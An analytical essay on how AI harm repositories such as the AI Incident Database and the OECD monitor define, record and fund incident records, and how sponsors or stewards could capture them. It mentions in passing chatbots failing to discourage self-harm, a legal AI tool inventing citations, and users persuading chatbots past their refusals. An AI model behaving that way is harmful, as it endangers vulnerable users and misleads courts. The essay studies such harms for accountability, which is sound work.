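# Keeping AI harm repositories funded, neutral and independent

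## What an AI harm repository is and how it can lose its independence

An AI harm repository is a maintained, searchable collection of records about harm that AI systems have caused or nearly caused, which people outside the organisation running it can use. Engineers consult these repositories to avoid repeating other people's failures. Researchers, journalists and lawmakers treat them as evidence of what goes wrong and how often.

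Two of the best-known repositories collect their records in different ways. The AI Incident Database (AIID), public since November 2020, relies on people to submit news articles and on human editors to turn them into records. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, and uses software to find events in news from around the world.

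A repository's steward is the organisation that runs it and decides what enters it and who may use it. The AIID's steward is a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. A steward is neutral if it applies the same rules for entry, wording and access regardless of who is named in a record or who funds the repository. Capture means that a party with a stake in the records has gained lasting control over which records are included, how they are worded or what is released. That party may be an industry, a government or the steward itself.

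### How the definition decides the count

Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. The AIID's definition is close to this, but under its editors' rules a near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). For example, a robot's dangerous movement qualifies if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because the built-in safeguard worked.

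The OECD draws its lines elsewhere. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm of four kinds:

- injury to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

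An event that could plausibly lead to one of these is an "AI hazard". Suppose a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster who has cloned a relative's voice. The AIID counts this as an incident, but under the OECD's wording it is a hazard because the customer lost no money. Laws can be narrower still. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that California's SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced AI models, such as loss of control that causes death or injury.

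The different definitions contribute to different totals. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two collections when the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 hazards. Definitions explain only part of that gap, because the two also gather news by different methods.

The definition of harm can change an industry's incident count even when the records stay the same. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) annotated a set of records from the AI Incident Database (AIID) using a stricter definition, which requires a direct link between harm to an identifiable entity and the AI system's behavior. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* show the counts under both this definition and a looser one. Under the stricter definition, information and communication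 drops from 82 incidents to 59, and education from 15 to 6. The ranking of industries also changes. Arts and entertainment has more incidents than transport under the looser definition (35 to 28) but fewer under the stricter one (19 to 21). Someone could therefore make one of these industries look worse by choosing a different definition, without altering the records.

### How one event became a record

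On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained legal citations that an AI tool had invented, and opposing counsel noticed. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* that a partner at the firm apologised to the judge by letter on 18 April. News outlets had reported the story by 21 April, and the AI Incident Database recorded it as *Incident 1558*.

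**Reporting.** Most harm is never reported. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel that a harm must pass through to be recorded: it has to be detectable, someone has to recognise AI as the cause, a trace has to survive, someone has to report it, the repository has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the definition. Incident 1558 was unusually likely to get through because the court file was public, the opponent had a motive to check the citations, and the firm was famous.

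A company that settles a complaint quietly can keep the event from reaching a repository, even if it has no influence over the repository itself. Silence can also protect third parties, such as the developer of the AI tool involved. The AIID's editors are not allowed to guess the developer when nobody has disclosed the tool, so Incident 1558 carries only the generic tag "Generative AI developers" and doesn't add to any AI company's incident count.

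Many gaps in a repository's records arise without bad intent. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which used 1,901 incidents to test what companies tell investors, notes that records built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking firms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone could report.

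**Submission.** Anyone may send a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), including a company's rivals or its publicists. The AIID's *About* page lists public relations managers among its current users. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 934 were anonymous, so outsiders could not easily spot a campaign to pad one company's list. In practice, the AIID depends more on its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, whom it credits with 3,336 reports, more than half of that total. His reading habits therefore shape much of what the editors consider.

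The OECD's monitor had no public submission route as of September 2025, though one was in development. A commercial news service supplied clusters of articles, and two OpenAI models sorted them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. This is a conflict of interest in principle, since *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. Testing whether this biases the sorting would require comparing how often the models discard stories about OpenAI with how often they discard similar stories about its competitors.

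Before accepting a submission, an AIID editor asks whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether the system helped produce the harm, whether there was harm or a credible near miss beyond ordinary inconvenience, and whether the evidence is adequate. Invented citations qualify once a lawyer files them in court, but normally not if they are caught in a private draft.

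The steward has the most power at this step, because "ordinary inconvenience" can be interpreted broadly. Atherton and McGregor also let editors depart from the rules when following them strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair. They ask for a brief note when a departure affects certain matters, such as the date or the boundary of the record.

Incident 1558 in the AIID merges articles from Reuters, The New York Times and The Guardian into one record. Under the AIID's rules, a later sanction or lawsuit over the same motion would join that record too. Merging prevents double counting, but it also gives editors the power to make a problem look smaller. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that a chatbot with millions of users can fail thousands of people in the same way, and editors must decide whether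 that is one incident or many.

The OECD's software tends to make the opposite error. It attaches articles to an event for four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. A company whose scandal stays in the news may therefore have several entries for one failure.

The two repositories describe the Sullivan & Cromwell affair differently. The AIID lists the court, the opposing law firm, the court-appointed liquidators and the parties to the case among those harmed. The OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026), which has a machine-written summary, lists only "Business" as affected. It justifies the incident label partly by citing harm to the judicial process, which is not named among the OECD's four kinds of harm. A researcher counting harm to courts could easily find the case in the AIID but miss it in the OECD's collection.

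Outsiders add further labels to AIID incidents. A project at MIT uses an outside firm's language model to rate them against the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. An earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* listed 35% of incidents as "high risk", and a later MIT page lists 26%. The set of incidents changed between the two, so the model's ratings may explain little of the drop, but readers cannot tell from the percentages alone.

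**Publication and reuse.** Incident 1558 belongs to a batch that entered the database between the beginning of May and the end of July, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). It therefore appeared between three and sixteen weeks after the filing. A steward who wanted to protect a company could delay an awkward record until people had stopped paying attention.

After a repository publishes its incident counts, others cite them without the caveats. In TIME, Booth (2026) cited a 50% yearly rise in AIID incident reports from 2022 to 2024 as a sign that AI's potential for harm had become clearer. Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw counts mix together how often AI does harm, how many people use it and how readily anyone reports it. Still, this kind of press attention gives companies and governments a reason to care about the entries.

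### Three ways to fail

The most obvious way a repository can fail is by running out of money. It has to pay for servers and editors even in a year when nothing new happens, and the AI Incident Database has already appealed for sponsors after a surge in traffic raised its hosting bill. This failure is at least visible, because new records stop appearing or the site goes offline.

Influence by an interested party is harder to see. The party can make its wishes known without writing them down, whether it is a funder, a government that hosts the repository, or a supplier whose data or software the repository cannot replace. The site stays online and records keep arriving while the repository's treatment of one company or ministry slowly changes.

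The steward can also misuse its control without outside pressure. It might keep the data from critics, charge for what volunteers gave freely, or avoid cases that could bring a lawsuit. A steward that raises money by pointing to a growing problem also has a reason to count doubtful cases as harm. Protecting the steward from funders does not prevent such misuse, and may make it worse if nobody else can overrule the steward.

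### Signs an outsider can check

| Sign | What to compare | Harmless cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Missing entries | The same company's events in another repository, in court files and in the queue of submissions | No newspaper covered the event |
| Softened wording | Titles against the attached sources, and against titles about other companies | Editors are waiting for a court's finding |
| Delayed release | Date of submission against date of publication | A backlog that affects everyone |
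| Refused access | Who gets the full data, and on what terms | Privacy of the people harmed |
| Narrowed definitions | Old and new entry rules, applied to the same records | The old rule was unworkable |

The AI Incident Database (AIID) makes several of these checks possible. Its *Apps and Summaries* page links to the submission queue, a list of reports with possible problems and a day-by-day calendar of submissions. The "Reporting Lag" chart is less useful here because it measures the time from an event to the first published article, which includes delays by journalists but not by the database's editors.

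Incident 1558 shows that a single sign can be ambiguous. Its title states that the firm "Reportedly Filed" a motion with AI-generated errors, although the firm had admitted this to the judge. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to state admitted events directly, and their model title for this case omits "reportedly". The record's title is more likely to be an old one that nobody has updated than a deliberately softened one, because their guide is dated October 2026, months after the record was added, and Atherton edited the record himself.

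The AIID's entry rules have shifted. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database chose to index harms spread across society, such as those of recommendation algorithms, even where no individual victim stood out. The 2026 guide by default excludes aggregate claims that nobody can tie to identifiable events or a bounded episode, and it files studies of general patterns as "issues". There are good editorial reasons for this change, and nothing in the guide points to outside pressure, but it could remove a class of complaints about large platforms from the incident count.

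The most telling check of a repository's independence is whether it treats incidents differently depending on who is involved. Press bias and backlogs also leave gaps in the record, but those gaps have little to do with who funds the repository. If incident titles about sponsors use "allegedly" more often than titles about other firms on similar evidence, or if reports about sponsors wait longer in the queue, press bias and backlogs are no longer a good explanation. This check only works for incidents that left some trace outside the repository.

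### Why survival is not enough

A repository survives if the site stays up and new records keep coming. It is credible if a reader who distrusts the steward can still verify its contents and has reason to think that awkward cases are treated the same as easy ones. These goals can conflict because the companies and governments that appear in the records are also among the repository's most likely funders. A steward that tones down titles and moves diffuse harms to a side list will receive fewer complaints and may find it easier to keep sponsors, which may help the repository survive. The number of records can keep rising while this happens.

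A repository that closes after a quarrel with its funder may still leave an archive that people trust, provided somebody else holds a copy. The AI Incident Database (AIID) offers its complete database for download and, according to its *Contact and Follow* page, releases its code under an open-source licence. This partly provides a right to copy and continue, meaning that outsiders are legally and technically able to take the data and code and carry on without the steward, though they would still have to find someone to do the editing.

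## How today's AI harm repositories are paid for and run

Few AI harm repositories have had steady funding to pay editors. In 2024, researchers at Georgetown's CSET identified five AI incident databases. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* describes such databases as relying mainly on public reports, volunteer data entry, and inconsistent donations. The best-known repositories now vary more than that description suggests.

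| Repository | Who runs it | Where records come from | Who decides what enters | How outsiders get the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Responsible AI Collaborative, a US nonprofit | Submissions, mostly of news articles | Human editors | Full download and a public data feed |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD, an intergovernmental body | Articles from a commercial news service | Language models applying the OECD's definitions | Up to 100 search results at a time |
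| AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) | An independent initiative that Charlie Pownall founded | Submissions, mostly of news articles | Human reviewers | Free online access |
| AI Incident Tracker | Researchers at MIT | The AIID | The AIID's editors; a language model adds ratings | Charts online; the records themselves from the AIID |

CSET's five also included the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which belongs to the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. AVID catalogues weaknesses in AI systems, whether or not they have harmed anyone, so its entries are hard to compare with incident counts.

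Member governments fund the OECD, so its monitor doesn't have to rely on donations. But those governments also buy and use AI systems that may appear in the monitor. Philanthropy has paid for some of the OECD's work too. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, lists a grant of $770,076 to Longview Philanthropy for "AI Policy Development at the OECD". The grant's title doesn't mention the monitor, and the money may have funded other work.

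The OECD's collection is also harder to preserve than the AIID's. Mengesha and colleagues could not download it in bulk, so they repeatedly changed the date range and combined batches of up to 100 results. If the OECD closed the monitor without warning, outsiders would probably have only parts of the collection.

### One editor's work feeds several repositories

MIT's tracker would have no new incidents to rate if the editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) stopped work. AIAAIC gathers its own cases but has also offered them to the AIID. *Why "AI Incidents"?*, an older version of the AIID's About page, lists Pownall among people whose incidents were waiting to be added. The AIID and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same news outlets, according to Mengesha and colleagues. When two repositories give the same account of an event, both may have relied on the same article.

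Atherton, the lead editor of the AI Incident Database (AIID), handles much of this material. The AIID credits him with 902 new incidents, about 60% of the 1,460 it held at around that time. Anonymous contributors come next with 156, followed by a former data editor with 93. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), an earlier analysis of 962 AIID incidents, also found that the top submitters were current or former AIID editors.

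Having one main editor, Atherton, helps to keep titles and judgements consistent, but a case he overlooks may be missing from the AIID, MIT's charts and any commercial product built on either. If he left, the AIID would lose its main finder and judge of cases. The About page names only one other incident editor, Sean McGregor, who is also the executive director. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US standards agency NIST, McGregor (2026) thanked an "editing team" consisting of Atherton alone.

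Some of the people who study the repositories also help run them. McGregor and two MIT researchers co-wrote the Mengesha paper, which contains the most detailed comparison of the AIID and the OECD's monitor. McGregor and Heather Frase both belong to the OECD's network of AI experts. Frase also sits on the AIID's board and co-wrote the CSET study of the five databases. Such overlap is common in a small field, and the Mengesha paper describes the AIID's biases openly. Still, few reviewers have no stake in the result, which makes the work of Richards and colleagues at Cambridge more valuable.

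### How the AIID went from grants to borrowed engineers

The AIID began in late 2018 as a spreadsheet. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls first building it with help from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by several large technology companies. Some of the companies that now appear in the database's records therefore had a voice in the nonprofit that first housed it.

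The AI Incident Database moved to a new nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, in 2022. The database's *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (2022) announced the nonprofit, a fivefold increase in funding, and jobs at market wages. By July the Collaborative had seven staff and a volunteer executive director. *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting* (Schwartz, 2022) lists four engineers and a paid database editor among the staff.

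Philanthropy covered much of this. The largest grant in public listings is $550,000 from the Waking Up Foundation in 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended another $100,000. The Collaborative also joined the 2023 cohort of a Mozilla fund for open-source auditing tools. By then the editors were struggling with the volume of fake images and other generated content. McGregor told the Mozilla Foundation that detecting AI harms had "never been so onerous".

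In February 2024 the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI) took over development of the AI Incident Database (AIID)'s code. DSRI is part of UL Research Institutes, the nonprofit research arm of the product-safety organisation UL. The Collaborative remained steward of the data, according to the AIID's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024). The About page now lists the four engineers from the Collaborative's 2022 staff list as part of DSRI.

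This arrangement keeps DSRI, which employs the programmers, out of decisions about individual incidents. But DSRI can still influence what outsiders can check, because its programmers maintain the submission queue, the download page and the list of flagged reports. If DSRI withdrew, editors could keep adding records for a while, but there might be nobody to fix the site when it broke. The AIID therefore comes close to single-sponsor dependence, in which losing one funder would stop the repository.

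UL is also connected to the board through Kristian Hammond, one of its three voting members, who founded a research centre at Northwestern University with UL money. The second member, Patrick Hall, is a business professor who has ties to AI risk consultancies and is a leading contributor of incident reports. The third, Frase, specialises in testing AI systems.

Earlier boards had more direct links to AI companies. The older About page lists Helen Toner as a voting member of the Collaborative's board while she also sat on OpenAI's. The volunteer executive director, Neama Dadkhahnikoo, worked as a product manager at Google Cloud. A staff member of Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on grants, attended as an observer. None of this is evidence that anyone altered a record, and Toner no longer has a governance role. But the current page is unreliable for checking such conflicts, because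 it still lists her on OpenAI's board, which she left in 2023.

### What the tax filings leave out

Unlike most nonprofits' tax returns, the Collaborative's give outsiders almost no idea of who supports it. Cause IQ's *Responsible AI Collaborative*, a summary of the filings, shows no revenue, expenses, assets or employees for 2023.

The Responsible AI Collaborative has a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and spends money on behalf of a project. According to the filing text in Granted AI's *Responsible Ai Collaborative*, the Collaborative reports all its expenses through the Players Philanthropy Fund. The fund's own tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, describes a service for athletes, celebrities and other donors. The fund sponsors hundreds of projects, according to Endaoment's *Players Philanthropy Fund*.

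Small projects often use fiscal sponsors to save the cost of keeping separate accounts. But a tax return that covers hundreds of projects is unlikely to show how much the AIID received from each donor. Outsiders can find individual grants but can't calculate what share of the budget each one provides. They also can't work out the value of the engineering work that DSRI donates. The Collaborative could solve much of this by publishing one page a year listing its income by source and the estimated value of donated work.

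### Why free access became expensive

The AIID keeps its running costs low by using services with free allowances. *Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, its guide for programmers, lists separate commercial suppliers for web hosting, search, the database itself, images and email. Google provides the translation. At least one outsider has copied the code on GitHub, including its history of more than 5,000 changes. The copy doesn't include the accounts with these suppliers, so a successor would need to open its own and pay for them once traffic grew.

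Traffic to the AI Incident Database (AIID) grew. In November 2025 the site sent out enough data for nearly 80,000 downloads of the whole database, and in December demand exceeded the free capacity of its servers. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) suspects that automated agents caused some of this traffic. He also counts more than 400,000 active users in 2025.

Most of those people and programs download the records for free, but each download adds a little to the bill. Charging for access or limiting downloads would reduce the cost but make the records harder to check and copy. McGregor chose to look for sponsors instead.

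### What sponsors get

In January 2026 McGregor invited a limited number of independent firms in AI safety and in governance, risk and compliance to become sponsors. Compliance firms sell software and advice that help other companies follow rules and avoid failures. The offer is a one-year trial, and Trustible, which sells AI governance software, leads the first group of sponsors.

McGregor gives two main reasons. The database needs steady money for upkeep as well as money for new projects, and he doubts that philanthropic funds suit upkeep, though he invites readers to correct him. He also argues that compliance firms already profit from the database. When someone searches Google for its web address, the first page of results is full of advertisements, and he would like the companies that bought them to pay the database instead.

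His doubt about philanthropy is only partly fair, because the Waking Up Foundation and Open Philanthropy both described their grants as support for maintaining the database. The problem seems to have been making the money last. Within two years of the founding grants, the Collaborative's own engineers had moved to DSRI's list, as one would expect if the grants had run down, although the Collaborative didn't give that as the reason.

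Under the first of the offer's four terms, sponsors get "direct input into the development of the database". This could mean only that they can ask for features such as a better search tool. But McGregor's list of what the money pays for includes "dataset development", by which he means adding and labelling new incidents and reports. If sponsors have input into that work, they could influence what the record contains.

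Trustible (2026) promises to play no role in the AI Incident Database's editorial decisions and not to influence which incidents it logs or how editors evaluate them. This is a useful public commitment, and anyone can hold Trustible to it. But it covers only Trustible, and McGregor's offer doesn't place the same limit on other sponsors.

Even a sponsor that keeps this promise could affect coverage by influencing what the editors work on. Suppose a firm with many banking customers asks for more detailed labels on financial incidents. The request is reasonable and doesn't interfere with any individual decision. But when one editor does most of the work, adding those labels leaves him less time for incidents in housing or policing. After a few years the finance records would be more detailed, and a reader might conclude that banks have more trouble with AI than landlords do.

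The second term is "early and guaranteed access to incident data and metadata". The early access is riskier than the guarantee. Trustible plans to alert customers when a new incident involves an AI model, supplier or use that they have registered with it. If it sent these alerts before publication, a company named in a draft record could press the editor to change it, or prepare a response before the people harmed knew about the record. The facts would seldom be secret, because most records come from published news, but sponsors would learn early that the editors had counted the event as an incident and whom they blamed for it.

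Selling early access also gives the steward a reason not to shorten the public's wait, since early access is worth paying for only if the public has to wait. This would matter much more if the delay were several weeks rather than an hour, but McGregor doesn't specify how early the access would be.

Guaranteed access is easier to defend, because a company that builds alerts on the data needs a reliable feed, and a paid connection could take some load off the public site. But if the Collaborative could no longer afford to serve everyone, its contracts would oblige it to serve sponsors first.

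The third term, brand partnerships, lets a sponsor associate its name with the database. Trustible's announcement also includes joint research with published findings. If a sponsor's own AI product failed, editors would have to record an incident against a company whose name they had helped to promote, and readers might reasonably question any delay or soft wording. Studies of industry funding in other fields suggest how often such ties affect findings.

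The fourth term is "additional benefits", which nobody can assess without knowing what the benefits are. Publishing the sponsorship contracts would be an easy way to disclose them.

A sponsor's industry affects how it might try to influence a repository. AI developers would usually prefer fewer and milder records. Compliance firms have a commercial interest in more records and more serious ones, because frightening incidents help sell their products. In Trustible's announcement, McGregor praises the company for using incidents to answer the question "why spend money on AI governance?" But compliance firms' customers are often companies that use AI and appear in the records, and they may want softer treatment. A compliance firm that sponsors a repository could therefore favour a high total while disliking particular entries.

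The Collaborative limits the offer to independent firms, so it at least avoids taking sponsorship from the large AI developers, which have a more direct interest in the records. The one-year term lets the Collaborative end a bad arrangement quickly, but also lets a displeased sponsor leave.

### Why companies and governments stay out

McGregor had hoped for more than a database that depends on volunteers and sponsors. The word "collaborative" in the nonprofit's name referred to a plan in which companies, governments and other groups would each collect incidents and share them. In June 2026 he wrote that after eight years this had not happened as he had hoped, and he largely blamed legal liability.

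His argument about companies starts from tort law, which lets people sue for harm. A claimant has to establish that harm occurred. If a company keeps a careful record of how its AI hurt someone and why, it may have to give that record to the claimant's lawyers during discovery, when each side must give the other relevant documents. A more honest and detailed record is more useful to the company's engineers, but also to the opposing lawyers.

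Recent cases have made this risk more concrete. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction trial, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. McGregor also points to Character.AI's settlement over a teenager's suicide and the growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI. He notes that companies already collect complaints, bug reports and lists of flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident".

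Governments have long helped to collect and share data on software security flaws, because companies and the public both gain when someone fixes a flaw. Data on harm to consumers is more politically contentious, since it can increase powerful companies' liability. For example, McGregor says that companies and politicians still contest the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority to publish data on dangerous products. Nevertheless, Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) names several policy groups that want a national AI incident database, and H.R. 9333, a bill from June 2026, would open a path to federal reporting.

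McGregor advises governments to start by collecting security incidents. In his NIST talk, he separates attacks on AI systems from deliberate misuse and from accidents. Misuse can count as a security incident if someone gets around a safeguard, for example by persuading a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. Accidents with no attacker, such as a medical AI inventing a fact about a patient, would not be collected until later. Starting with security incidents may be the only version that could pass soon, but it would at first leave out many of the failures for which companies are most likely to be liable.

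His advice to companies has a similar limit. He suggests that in-house lawyers turn incidents into new engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make products safer, but it would add nothing to the public record, and if it works well, a company will have less reason to share anything.

It is unclear how much liability explains companies' silence, but the AIID offers limited evidence of their willingness to speak. At the end of 2022, it invited organisations named in its records to submit responses (McGregor, 2022, *AI Incident Database System Updates and Recent Developments*). Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents since then had a response. Incidents in which a major technology company had both built and used the system drew few or no formal responses.

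Fear of lawsuits could explain these figures, since a company's statement about an incident could later be used as an admission in court. There are also simpler explanations: a company may see no benefit in drawing attention to an old story, or may never learn that the database has a page about it. Some companies may have responded elsewhere without an editor adding the response to the record. Researchers could try to separate these causes by comparing response rates before and after a law that protected such statements, or between countries with stronger and weaker liability rules. McGregor's account is informed by years of asking companies to take part, but it also attributes the problem to causes outside his own organisation.

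### What studies of coverage have measured

Several studies have tried to measure how far reliance on news coverage distorts the record.

Mengesha and colleagues used both main collections to study how often AI chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025. They used a language model to search the records for matches, then inspected the results.

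| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD entries that matched | 8 | 77 |
| Distinct individual cases among those OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
| AIID incidents that matched | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among those AIID incidents | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated conversations that went wrong | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The OECD's raw count rose almost tenfold, but most of the increase came from duplicates and articles about the general problem. After removing these, the researchers were left with three individual cases for 2025. The AIID was better at keeping events separate, but half of its matches for 2025 weren't individual cases either. Three were safety tests, and three were articles combining many people's experiences.

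The last row comes from a different method. The researchers combined estimates of chatbot use with OpenAI's figures on how many users showed signs of suicidal planning and how often its models responded badly. By this estimate, relevant conversations tripled from 4 million to 12 million, while the share that went wrong fell from about 60% to about a third. Total harm therefore grew even though the average conversation became safer. Nobody could have learned this from either repository's records alone.

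The estimate's obvious weakness is that it applies OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, although OpenAI's share of users was falling and Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. It also relies on OpenAI's own account of how often its product fails. Repositories that want to turn counts into rates will often have to get the denominator from the companies they are tracking.

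The repositories' definitions create other gaps. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. Both collections treat an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition calls it "sudden", which makes it even harder for slow harms to be included. The researchers excluded the OECD's monitor because software curates it and they considered its definition broader.

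According to Mengesha and colleagues, the cases most likely to enter a repository are sudden, dramatic and clearly due to AI, with an English-speaking victim who has resources and speaks up. As an example of a case least likely to be recorded, they imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. The example has to be hypothetical because nobody can list the real cases that left no trace.

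These studies show that the records are skewed, but not whether anyone skewed them on purpose. A shortage of incidents from poor countries looks the same whether newspapers ignored them, an editor lacked time or a sponsor preferred other topics. None of the three studies compared how the repositories treated funders with how they treated everyone else. Two of the studies were published in 2025, before the sponsorship trial began, so they couldn't have detected any effect of the new sponsors.

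A researcher could still use those older snapshots as a baseline to check whether the treatment of companies connected to sponsors changed after January 2026. The sponsors are easy to identify, but compliance firms seldom appear in incident records. Their connections with their customers matter more, and Trustible promises to keep its customers' data confidential. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell which companies in the database are paying one of its sponsors.

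## Why shared records are underfunded and how funders gain control: the theory

People who use a shared record often fail to pay for it. Economists usually explain this with the idea of a public good, which is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to keep from people who haven't paid. In *Squaring Circles*, Neylon describes repositories for data, articles and code as very close to this ideal. An open AI harm repository is similar, since reading an incident record doesn't use it up and anyone can download it.

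### Why each user leaves the bill to others

A repository that costs $1 million a year to run might have 200 users, such as insurers, hospitals and law firms, who each value it at $20,000 a year. Together they would value it at $4 million, four times its cost. If each paid $5,000, the repository would cover its costs and every user would be $15,000 better off.

But each user would do better still if the others paid. Suppose the repository becomes more useful in proportion to its budget. Every dollar a user gives then creates $4 of benefit, but 200 users share it, so the giver gets back only two cents. A user who considers only its own finances will give nothing. If all 200 reason this way, nobody funds the repository even though they all want it.

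Setting a fixed target doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the repository will close unless all 200 users pay their $5,000, and each is 99% likely to pay. The chance that the other 199 all pay is about 13.5%. A user who pays without any promise of a refund therefore spends $5,000 for an expected benefit of about $2,700.

The steward could ask for pledges instead, and collect the money only if enough users sign up. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why this also tends to fail. Users who expect enough others to pledge have no reason to sign. If the steward requires all 200 pledges, any user can refuse to sign until the others pay it to join. The other 199 stand to gain almost $3 million between them, so a holdout could ask for a large payment.

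The problem gets worse as the group grows. Olson (2008) notes in *collective action*, a later summary, that each of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit from acting for the group, while each of a million gets a millionth. Larger groups also cost more to organise.

Olson's prediction that large groups won't pay voluntarily became known as the "zero contribution thesis", according to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Taken literally, it is too strong, because volunteers send reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID) and foundations have paid for some of its upkeep. Olson thought his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic organisations. It better explains why the firms that profit from the AIID rarely pay for it than why donors sometimes do.

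### What a fee solves and whom it shuts out

The steward could put the repository behind a password and charge $5,000 a year. All 200 users would pay, because access is worth $20,000 a year to each of them. This would solve the money problem without yet excluding anyone.

The example also has 2,000 occasional readers, including reporters, students and people whom an AI system has harmed. Each would get $500 of benefit a year, or $1 million in total. Serving them would cost the steward very little, but the fee shuts them all out. A cheaper rate for individuals would let some of them in, but employees of the law firms could then sign up as individuals.

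Charging also forces the steward to ban subscribers from sharing copies, or one subscription would soon serve everyone. The ban would take away the right to copy the repository and continue it. Charging would also shut out some of the people most likely to notice a missing incident, such as the person it happened to.

Neylon (2017), in *Sustaining Scholarly Infrastructures through Collective Action*, draws on Olson to identify three other ways of paying for such services:

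- A government can compel users to contribute, usually through a tax.
- The steward can offer contributors something extra that other users don't get.
- A small number of organisations can agree to pay on behalf of many.

Each funding method gives somebody new leverage over the repository. A tax makes it depend on the government that collects the tax. If five industry associations each pay $200,000 on behalf of their members, the steward has only five funders to persuade, but it loses a fifth of its budget if any one of them withdraws.

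Many of the large organisations that Olson studied survived by offering their members extra benefits. American farmers who joined their county Farm Bureau in its early years got technical advice and priority access to a government-funded farming expert, while other farmers had to wait or go without. This gave farmers a reason to pay dues, which lobbying could not do because it was for all farmers, members or not. The AIID offers sponsors early access, which works in the same way but risks giving the steward a reason to keep everyone else waiting.

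Sometimes one user values a repository enough to pay its full cost. If a large insurer valued the imaginary repository at $1.2 million a year, it would gain $200,000 after paying the full cost, and the other 200 users could then pay nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Such an arrangement can keep a repository open for years, but it also gives the organisation that pays the power to close the repository.

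### How a few parties with large stakes get their way

The parties with the largest stakes in a harm repository may want it weaker. Suppose five AI developers would each lose $300,000 a year in sales and legal costs if the repository recorded their failures fully. Their combined loss of $1.5 million is much smaller than the 200 users' gain of $4 million. But if $100,000 could get the entry rules narrowed, a single developer would profit even if it paid the full amount. No single user would spend more than $20,000 to stop it, and each would hope that somebody else paid.

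The developers can also coordinate more easily because there are only five of them. Olson used this logic to explain why business lobbies are so common. Of 421 American trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. A few firms often sustained the larger associations too. At the National Association of Manufacturers, about 5% of members supplied half the money, and fewer than 1% had held 63% of the directorships. These figures are old and don't prove that contributions won firms those directorships, since large firms might have won them anyway.

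Olson thought that small industry groups were powerful on narrow questions, such as a tariff or a tax loophole, where they were usually the only organised side. On broad national questions they faced unions and other large organisations, and the manufacturers' association often lost. By the same reasoning, AI developers may find it hard to stop a popular law on incident reporting but easier to change how an official form defines "serious injury".

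People harmed by AI are at the other extreme. Olson ended his book with the "forgotten groups", such as migrant farm workers and consumers, who share important interests but have no lobby. People rejected by a faulty hiring tool are even harder to organise, because many don't know that a machine was involved or who else was rejected.

The economist George Stigler applied similar reasoning to governments in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation and benefits most from it. Citizens have little reason to study a rule that costs each of them a few dollars, while the industry that gains from it can offer politicians votes and money. Industries also want rules that keep out new competitors. Large AI developers might therefore accept a costly duty to report incidents. An extra $2 million a year would be minor for a company with $10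 billion in revenue, but it might put a start-up with $5 million out of business.

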